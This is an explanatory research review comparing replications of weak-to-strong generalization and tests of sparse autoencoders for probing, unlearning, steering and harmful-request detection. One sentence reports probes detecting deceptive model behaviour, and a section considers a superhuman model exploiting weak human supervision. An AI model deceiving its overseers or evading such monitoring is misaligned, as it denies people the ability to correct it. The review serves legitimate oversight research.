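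The dispute with the OpenAI group is partly about the baseline. Somerstep and colleagues hold that the method has worked only if the student beats the same large model without weak supervision. Suppose a teacher scores 40%, the untouched large model 70%, the student 60% and a model trained on true labels 80%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5, even though the training lowered the large model's score by ten points. The untouched model is the more relevant baseline for someone deciding whether to use the method, provided it can already attempt the task.

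They say the OpenAI group (Burns and colleagues) did not make this comparison, but the group's appendices contain part of it. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. On seven language datasets, the largest models did about as well from a prompt with five correctly labelled examples as from weak-to-strong training. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than the prompt, and much better for small and medium-sized models.

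Somerstep's group proposes refinement as an alternative. The large model sees a few of the teacher's answers in its prompt, infers what they have in common and answers the remaining questions itself. It then trains on these new answers. In the Billy the Kid example, the refined answer kept the pirate voice and named Paul Newman.

Refinement also has drawbacks and limits. GPT-4o judged the answers to a set of factual questions on a scale from 1 to 10. With Llama 2 as teacher, GPT-4o-mini scored higher for content after refinement than after bootstrapping (7.33 versus 3.79), but lower for style (7.99 versus 8.42). On another question set, with Falcon as teacher, refinement brought the style score to only 4.10. In mathematics, refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, but GPT-4o-mini gained little, and Somerstep's group thinks more sophisticated methods may be necessary. A student that already solves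 most of the problems probably learns little from a weaker model's examples.

These results provide little evidence about the confidence loss. The group could not change the training loss of models that OpenAI hosts, so it gave each question two answers, one from the teacher and one from the large model. This preserved content but lost much of the style. The real confidence loss weighs the two sources example by example during training, so it could have performed better or worse.

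### When the student learns the mistakes

Several conditions weaken the effect by making the teacher's mistakes easier for the student to learn. The OpenAI group created sets of labels with the same number of errors but different patterns. The student could average out random errors, but when the group flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student had a simple spurious cue to follow and began copying the errors much sooner. The PGR varied widely across the patterns, although the teacher's accuracy was the same each time. The same method could therefore succeed or fail depending on which teacher a group chose.

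Longer training can also turn a success into a failure. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels. Theoretical work supports this pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a small image network and finds that, with plentiful data, the gain appears early and further training reduces it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds in which the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective, and advises against fitting the weak labels too closely. A second group that trains until the student fits the weak labels, as it would with true labels, may therefore report a failure that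 stopping earlier would have avoided.

In the standard procedure, the teacher labels questions from the same dataset it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that when the teacher labels data from a different source, the student rarely recovers as much of the gap. This matters because the method is intended for people supervising models on problems unlike those they know how to judge.

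### What pretraining contributes

If weak labels only bring out what the student already knows, a student that knows nothing should not benefit from them. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using 471 saved versions of two large models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, from different stages of pretraining. Smaller models from the same families acted as teachers on two public datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Students from the earliest stages, such as the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not beat their teachers. Students from later stages did better, until performance levelled off with some fluctuation.

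Their explanation is geometric. The student has to find the one direction in a very high-dimensional space on which the right answer depends. A randomly initialised student starts almost at a right angle to that direction, and noise in training obscures it. Pretraining, which they model as finding the direction in which the data vary most, can start the student close enough for the training signal to move it towards the right direction. The teacher's systematic errors then limit how close it gets. The proof guarantees this only for starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, but in simulations it worked from as far as 50 degrees.

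The theory makes the early failures less surprising. In it, a student without pretraining does worse than its teacher even when it trains on true labels, so there is no gap to recover. A more informative finding is that the accuracy of a linear probe on the pretrained model helps predict which students benefit. For Pythia on harmlessness, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the student later did. Across the experiments, it was a better predictor than the usual measure of pretraining progress. A group whose attempt fails could use such a probe to check whether its pretrained student represented the task.

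Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student has already learned a small set of directions that includes the right one, but not which one it is. They prove that a specialised teacher's outputs can lead the student to the right direction while it retains most of what it learned about other tasks. Ordinary supervised training can make the same student forget related tasks. But the weak-to-strong procedure also uses different inputs, which the student generates and which are concentrated on the relevant task, so the advantage need not come from the weak labels. The experiments use only synthetic data.

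Some theories show a gain from weak-to-strong training even when the student has no pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) is one example, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that there are others. They limit their claim to language models, where they see pretraining as the central mechanism.

### How far the attempts overlap

The overlap table for the three main attempts looks like this:

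| | Burns and colleagues | EleutherAI | Somerstep and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | OpenAI | EleutherAI | University of Michigan and IBM |
| Code | Original code | Partly OpenAI's released code | Fine-tuning of hosted models |
| Base models | GPT-4 family, before any chat training | Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B | Small open models teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini |
| Training data | 22 language datasets, chess, ChatGPT comparisons | The same 22 datasets with three additions | Persona, mathematics and science questions |
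| Baselines | The teacher, and in places the untuned model | The teacher, and cross-entropy training for the modifications | The untuned model and plain fine-tuning |
| Measure | PGR from accuracy | PGR from ROC AUC, which scores how well a model ranks right answers above wrong ones | GPT-4o's ratings of content, style and correctness |
| Tuning effort | Methods tuned on smaller models and eight datasets | One main setting for fine-tuning, a wider search for probes | No control over the training loss |

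EleutherAI's success makes it unlikely that the basic effect depends on something peculiar to OpenAI's models. It is weaker evidence against problems with the datasets or the code, which the two attempts partly share. The developers of OpenAI's released code, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, warn in its notes that it is not well tested and does not use the paper's exact settings, although they found similar results with large size gaps and several seeds. The experiments with Pythia and OLMo add other models and other data, and students from late in pretraining also beat their teachers in those experiments. The basic effect is therefore well supported for classification and preference tasks like these.

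Somerstep's results don't refute it, because they address a different question with different tasks. They suggest that fine-tuning on a weak model's written answers can damage a capable chat model. This is worth testing independently, with open models and a measure that doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

There is much less evidence on the proposed improvements. The confidence loss has one clear success, on language datasets with a very large compute gap between teacher and student. EleutherAI tested it at a small gap and Somerstep's group tested only a substitute, so neither tried to reproduce that success under the original conditions. Strong-to-strong training and the probe methods did not bring consistent gains in one implementation each, at one pair of model sizes. More tests at the same sizes would add little. The next useful test of the confidence loss would use a student with at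 least several thousand times the teacher's compute, where the original results give some reason to expect a benefit.

### Models that know more than people

No one has directly tried weak-to-strong training on models beyond human ability. Computing the performance gap recovered (PGR) requires true labels, and nobody would have them for the tasks that matter most. The case that the method would work on such models rests on an analogy between a small model and a human supervisor, and the OpenAI group names two main ways the analogy could fail.

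A superhuman model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. In the group's experiments, larger students copied their teachers' errors less than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but those students had not learned to imitate small models during pretraining. To test the worst case, the group added the teacher's answer to every prompt, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

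The students' pretraining data may also have included similar questions with answers. Superhuman knowledge would not be available as answered questions, and could be harder to bring out. The image experiment is some evidence against this worry, since its students had learned from unlabeled pictures and still recovered about half of the gap.

In a related experiment, the group used only correct labels. They fine-tuned models on solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models improved on the average puzzle, but on the hard ones they did no better than without the training. The result depends on the task, since large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range of questions. If people can label only the easier part of a problem, a failure like the one in chess would limit the method even when every label is right.

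Because its results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes that even if a model happens to generalise in the desired way, someone has to verify this against a source of true answers more reliable than ordinary human judgement. Burns and colleagues suggest a test that could be run now, in which third-grade children supervise today's strongest models. Adults could check whether a strong model copies human mistakes more readily than it copies a small model's, but the test would only cover questions that some people can answer.

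## Do the failures of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks add up?

Unlike weak-to-strong training, a single recipe that several groups varied, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more general tool that groups have tested on quite different tasks. Four studies from late 2024 and early 2025 found that simpler methods usually did those tasks as well or better. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had released a large public collection of SAEs, cited these results when it lowered the priority of its own SAE research. Whether the failures justify that decision depends on how independent they are and which claim they count against.

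### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each layer represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because the same one may be high for several unrelated topics. A common explanation is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, a pattern across many numbers, and lets the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover those directions.

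It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list *z* and sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, which leaves only a few active. The decoder multiplies each active entry by that entry's own direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. An entry together with its direction is called a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the loss that training minimises as

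loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of active latents, and λ is the penalty for each one.

Suppose the activations are only two numbers and the dictionary holds three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can represent the activations (3, 4) as 3A + 4B or as 5C. Both are exact, but 5C uses one latent instead of two, so its loss is lower by λ. For the activations (3, 4.2), C alone leaves a squared error of about 0.014, while an exact reconstruction needs two latents. If λ is larger than that error, C alone still gives the lower loss. So an SAE can discard small parts of the activations, even if a later task needs them.

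An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find. After training, researchers (or, more often, another language model) look at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and write a label for it. Researchers hope that the latents match the concepts used by the model being studied. If so, people could see which concepts the model is representing, discover ones they had not thought to look for, and strengthen or suppress them.

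Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are older than today's language models. Two groups published papers applying them to language models in 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues in September and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in October. Both reported latents that people could interpret. But there is no known list of the concepts a model really uses to compare the latents with, so later work mostly measured how well SAEs reconstruct activations with few latents. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones or that they are useful.

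### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help people understand a model's goals, they should already make something possible that is hard to do without them. The team tested whether classifiers could detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the team's own collection. The team trained the classifiers on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including some that disguised harmful intent in new ways and some that looked harmful but weren't.

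The team expected SAEs to do better on these unfamiliar requests. A linear probe uses all the numbers in the activations, so it can fit accidental patterns in the training data. A classifier limited to a few latents should have to rely on the concepts that matter.

The linear probe handled unfamiliar requests better than the classifiers built on SAE latents. Its AUROC on those requests was 0.999, which means that it almost always scored a harmful request above a harmless one. A classifier using a single latent could not even fit the training data. With about 20 latents, the classifier fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score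 fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

The test was somewhat unfavourable to SAEs. No method can meaningfully beat a score of 0.999, so the SAE classifiers could at best match it. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. For example, they found from the latents that only the harmless training requests included questions, a pattern the linear probe would probably have exploited. Still, the SAE classifiers had a fair chance to draw, and they did worse.

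### Probes on 113 datasets

SAEs may fail on one task only because it suits them badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 datasets. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each one, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They compared the results with those of five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

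With so many classifiers, some SAE classifier would have scored best on some datasets by luck. To avoid counting such wins, the group imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score.

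The group then tested harder conditions in which a few meaningful latents should help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. The SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 after the group translated the prompts into French.

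An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. It used each latent's highest value in the text, whereas Kantamneni's group used only the value at the last token (a word or part of a word). When the group switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAEs beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When the group added a baseline that used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

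*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when its two lead authors looked hard for a strong baseline. This discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to win.

### Unlearning and steering

Developers may want a model to forget dangerous knowledge without losing the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with questions about hazardous biology. Setting a single biology latent to a negative value could remove some of the knowledge with little effect outside biology, but setting it to zero did not work. Removing several topics required changing several latents at once, which caused side effects similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method. This is a partial success for SAEs, but it gives developers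 no reason to prefer them to the fine-tuning method.

Steering means altering a model's activations as it writes so that its answer includes a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. In an example from later work by Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered towards "China" was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended sights in Beijing. The answer scored 2 for the concept and 0 overall.

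The benchmark also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text:

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
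| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It subtracts the average activations for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

The published labels come from a language model, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that shallow labels are at least partly to blame for the poor results. The last two rows seem to support this for detection, where using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The same change did not improve steering. A latent that is active when a concept appears in the text may not make the model write about that concept.

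### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but said they weren't reason enough to change direction. They wrote that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because it isn't yet clear which tasks suit SAEs.

They also couldn't tell from their data why their attempt had failed, which is another case of Duhem's problem. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or the latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that using only a few latents gives no protection against the accidental ones. Better SAEs might fix some of these faults but not others.

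They changed their minds because there were so few successes. They argued that if current SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it shouldn't have been so hard for researchers to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the baselines. The parallel projects on probing, unlearning and steering had all found negative results. The few successes with a clear comparison were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text.

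Publication bias strengthens this argument because it mostly hides failures. Kantamneni's group knew of only two earlier papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks, but if convincing successes had been common, researchers would probably have published more of them.

The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon. The hope of such a transformation had been the best justification for the field's large investment in SAEs, so the team suspected that the field was somewhat over-invested and turned to other topics, such as how two versions of a model differ. It did not call SAEs useless, and it encouraged work on their limitations. Deciding to change topics requires less evidence than judging the idea itself.

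### How far the four studies overlap

The team described its decision as a response to its own project and parallel outside work, but that work was not entirely from outside.

| | Smith and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Farrell and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | DeepMind, including Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy | Mainly MIT, with Rajamanoharan and Nanda | Includes Conmy | Mainly Stanford |
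| SAEs | Gemma Scope, original and retrained on chats | Gemma Scope, with Llama Scope as a check | SAEs for Gemma models | Gemma Scope |
| Base models | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 8B as a check | Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| Task | Detecting harmful requests | 113 classification tasks | Removing hazardous knowledge | Steering and detecting concepts |
| Baselines | Linear probe | Five kinds of classifier | A fine-tuning method | Prompting, fine-tuning and learned directions |
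| Measure | AUROC on unfamiliar requests | AUROC of the method picked on validation data | Knowledge removed and side effects | A language model's ratings, and AUROC |
| Tuning effort for SAEs | Several ways of retraining them and two of choosing latents | Compared many SAEs before choosing | One or several latents, zero or negative values | Steering strength chosen for each concept |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind report and the unlearning paper. Only the AxBench authors are separate, and even they thank Nanda for suggestions on choosing latents. Studies with authors in common can have the same blind spots, but Rajamanoharan, Nanda and Conmy are unlikely to have been biased against the method, since they had all helped to build Gemma Scope and were reporting the shortcomings of their own work.

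The shared SAEs matter more. At least three of the four studies used Gemma Scope, and all three tested layer 20 of a version of Gemma 2 9B. If Gemma Scope captures that layer poorly, that would worsen the results of all three.

Some evidence counts against this explanation of the probing results. Kantamneni's group repeated its core experiments with Llama Scope, a collection that other researchers had trained on a different company's model using a different SAE design, and got similar results. The DeepMind report adds that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. AxBench had no such check, so its result on steering could depend much more on Gemma Scope and its labels.

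### The dispute over steering

The replies to AxBench mostly concern which latents to use. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to words in the input from latents that make the model produce certain words. Few latents do both. To find the second kind, they strengthen a latent while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with that latent become more likely. This takes one short run per latent and no labelled examples. They then tested the method on AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, keeping only latents that scored well:

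| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but selection itself multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest came from rerunning the test, and they attribute that increase to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The baselines might also have risen if rerun, but the comparison uses their old scores.

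Selection also changes what the score measures. Each concept in this benchmark is paired with a latent, so dropping a latent removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the baselines' averages cover all the concepts. The SAE's average is then a reasonable measure for someone who wants to know whether good steering latents exist, but it is less useful to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept whose latent was dropped.

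Jørgensen and Hansen wrote their paper as a partial rebuttal of AxBench, and the second half of its title claims that SAEs *can* outperform simple baselines. They replaced the published labels with ones derived from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". If a latent was often active in posts with one tag and rarely in others, that tag became its label. They kept only tags with enough posts, applied Arad's test, and took the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair.

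On several forums, the resulting scores were about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA. When steered towards "alcohol", for instance, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking too much. Prompting still did better overall.

Some of their checks were careful. They tuned the method on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four other forums for testing. They also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' published labels, and got scores close to AxBench's, so an unusually lenient judge can't explain the improvement. Removing Arad's test made only a modest difference, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels.

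The comparison with LoRA was less fair. Jørgensen and Hansen let their procedure choose the concepts, but took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different ones. The procedure's concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on AxBench's. Their method also needs labelled posts, which removes one of the attractions of SAEs. Anyone with the same posts could calculate a difference in means for each tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not test whether that would steer just as well.

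They also failed to steer a Llama model well with Llama Scope. The evidence for SAE steering therefore depends on Gemma Scope as much as the evidence against it does.

The two replies make it likely that AxBench underestimated how well these SAEs can steer when they represent the concept well. They don't establish that SAEs beat simple baselines. To test that, a group could take the concepts from the SAEs' features, train LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference in means for the same concepts, and score all the methods with the same instructions and judge.

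### What people still use SAEs for

The DeepMind team still recommended SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't know what they are looking for. It was most enthusiastic about using them to investigate mysterious failures in models. It also saw promise in using them to audit models, suggest hypotheses about collections of labelled text, and remove concepts from image generators.

The team had the most success using sparse autoencoders to find faults in data, and Kantamneni's group had a similar experience. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation could tell AI-written texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.82. This led the group to notice that the AI texts in its dataset more often ended in a full stop, a quirk of the dataset unrelated to how AI writes. A linear probe also revealed this quirk when the group ran it over a large body of text and looked at which words it responded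 to.

SAEs did nothing unique here, but the lead authors say SAEs made the work considerably easier, partly because labelled latents were already available online. They also suspect that a probe would miss a quirk that was only the second or third most useful clue. A benchmark that gave people a short time to find as many such quirks as possible might therefore favour SAEs.

In 2026 researchers are still trying to make SAEs work on the tasks where they failed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores, which are the ones usually chosen, aren't the best for steering, so the problem Arad's group tackled remains open. On unlearning, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success in its title, and two papers from September 2026, *Test-Time Unlearning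 via Sparse Autoencoder* and *Neuralyzing the Trace*, have the same goal.

Jørgensen and Hansen themselves expect little from SAE steering in commercial products, because they regard it as controlled damage to the model. They value it more as a research tool for checking what a latent represents. If strengthening a latent makes the model write about baseball, "baseball" is probably the right label. If the latent has only been matched to a set of texts about baseball, the match could be an accident of those texts.

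### Which claim the failures count against

The narrowest claim is that current SAEs beat simple baselines at probing, unlearning and steering. The failures are strong evidence against it, especially for probing, where they cover more than a hundred datasets and two collections of SAEs. Three studies used Gemma Scope, but this hardly weakens the evidence because the claim is about SAEs like those. Steering is less settled, but prompting has outperformed SAEs in every comparison so far.

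DeepMind cared about a broader claim, that SAEs are a big step forward. Suppose that SAEs have a 50% chance of beating a strong baseline on any sensible task if this claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim would drop to 36% after one failure and to 9% after four independent ones. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the available SAEs are too poor to win at anything, whether or not SAEs in general are a big step forward. Four failures would then leave that person 31% confident. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why DeepMind could treat each result as weak and still act on all of them together, and why better SAEs could reopen the question. However, Kantamneni's group found no significant improvement in probing across eight newer designs.

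The failures are much weaker evidence on whether sparse dictionaries are useful at all. In all four studies the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted, which favours methods that learn from labelled examples of it. A reader of the lead authors' post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose such a test, because the concept may be a mixture of many simpler ones or the model may not represent it clearly at the chosen layer. An ordinary probe can still use many weak clues in these cases, but a few latents cannot. The DeepMind team has also become unsure that a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

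Kantamneni's group suggests testing SAE probes on small models trained on board games, where researchers know which features the model should represent. This could serve as a positive control. If a dictionary made of those known features still performed worse than a linear probe, the probing failures would be weak evidence against SAEs as a tool for discovery. If it performed much better, the failures would suggest a fault in how current SAEs learn their dictionaries.

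## Do different sparse autoencoder designs agree with one another?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) must keep nearly all of its latents at zero, and researchers have found several ways to make it do so. Each resulting design is a separate implementation of the same idea, that a sparse dictionary can recover the concepts a model uses. Two designs can agree in their benchmark scores even if their dictionaries contain different directions, so this kind of agreement may support the idea less than it seems to. Most published comparisons cover only scores.

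### Six ways to keep latents at zero

The main designs work as follows:

- The 2023 papers by Cunningham's and Bricken's groups used ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' values.
- Gated SAEs, from Google DeepMind in 2024, use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to decide how strongly.
- TopK SAEs, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2024, have no penalty. They keep the K highest latents for each token and set the rest to zero.
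- JumpReLU SAEs, also from DeepMind in 2024, give each latent its own learned threshold and set it to zero whenever it falls below that. Gemma Scope uses this design.
- BatchTopK SAEs, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda (2024), keep the highest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than K and others fewer.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nanda and two others published in 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. Each has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which should stop the SAE from breaking general concepts into fragments. They usually choose the active latents with BatchTopK.

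The L1 penalty pushes latents below the values that would best reconstruct the activations, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a latent would reconstruct the activations exactly at a value of 5. The SAE minimises (5 − *z*)² + λ*z*, where *z* is the latent's value and λ is the size of the penalty. The minimum is at *z* = 5 − λ/2, so if λ is 1, the latent settles at 4.5. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all avoid shrinkage.

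TopK and BatchTopK can keep different latents given the same values. Suppose four latents have the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one token and 2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on the next. If K is 2, TopK keeps the two highest values on each token, which are 5 and 4 on the first and 2 and 0.6 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest values across both tokens, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

The designs are less independent than they look, because Nanda is an author of the papers behind four of them. But other groups have checked some of the claims. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team compared Gated and TopK SAEs with L1 ones. With a similar number of active latents, Gated and TopK SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well, and both did clearly better than the L1 design. The team also scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between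 the SAEs in how consistently their latents responded to a pattern or how complex the pattern was.

Yet many more latents fired frequently in the Gated SAEs than in the L1 SAEs. In a Gated SAE with 37 active latents on average, 4,998 latents responded to more than one token in a thousand, compared with 360 in an L1 SAE with 38 active. The team described its results as preliminary and pointed out that a design could reduce shrinkage and improve reconstruction without changing the directions, so it was hard to tell whether the new dictionaries were any better.

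### Recovering directions that are already known

Researchers need data with a known right answer to check a dictionary's content. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of these directions, at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Random directions in 100 dimensions almost never have a similarity that high.

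In the easier version of the data, all directions were equally common. In the harder one, the most common directions occurred up to about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, which is closer to what researchers find in language models.

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, tested two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. On the easier data, both explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. On the harder data, both explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 directions (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common. The paper described this as a fundamental limitation of current SAEs, and its abstract concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary of the paper on Hugging Face called SAEs "barely better than random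 baselines".

The later version added the Matryoshka and TopK designs. In the harder data, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. In the easier data, where BatchTopK and JumpReLU had found almost nothing, TopK recovered 99.9%.

TopK's success is a positive control, showing that an SAE could recover the directions from these data and that the measure could detect this. The other designs' failures still count against those implementations, but not against SAEs in general. The two designs in the first version were also a narrow sample, because the same group trained both and, after training, researchers normally convert a BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents.

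Korznikov's group narrowed its conclusion accordingly. The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the site of ICML, a machine-learning conference, says that three of four designs recover few of the directions and that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery. The group now describes its paper as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Design or tuning?

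The size of the gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising, because they differ mainly in whether they fix the number of active latents per token or per batch. The true number of active directions varied around 20 from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If anything, this variation should have favoured BatchTopK, which can also vary the number of active latents between samples. A badly chosen setting might therefore explain some of the gap.

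The number of active latents is one setting known to cause errors. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five directions, with two active on average. The first direction tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with two active latents learned all five directions perfectly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. During training, it mixed some of the first direction into the latents for the other four, because one latent could then partly represent two directions. When the first direction instead tended to be absent if another was present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it.

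The training objective rewards these mixtures. In a larger test with 50 directions and 11 active on average, an SAE restricted to 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same restriction. Choosing the dictionary with the lower reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one.

The number of active latents can also affect which design looks better. In Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly when few latents were active, but JumpReLU was much better at probing when many were. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which can be adjusted to suit it.

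However, none of this explains the failures on the Korznikov group's artificial data. The number of active latents was right on average, and the directions occurred independently, so there were no correlations to exploit. Another setting, such as the learning rate or the length of training, might still have suited TopK better than the other designs.

Korznikov's group also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a more realistic set of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published in 2026. Recovery here means the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest latent.

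| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Every design improved with more active latents, so the number of active latents accounts for some of the poor recovery. But TopK did better with 20 active latents than the other designs did with 100. Reconstruction was also more informative here than one might expect from the paper's main argument, since at 20 active latents the designs rank in the same order on reconstruction as on recovery.

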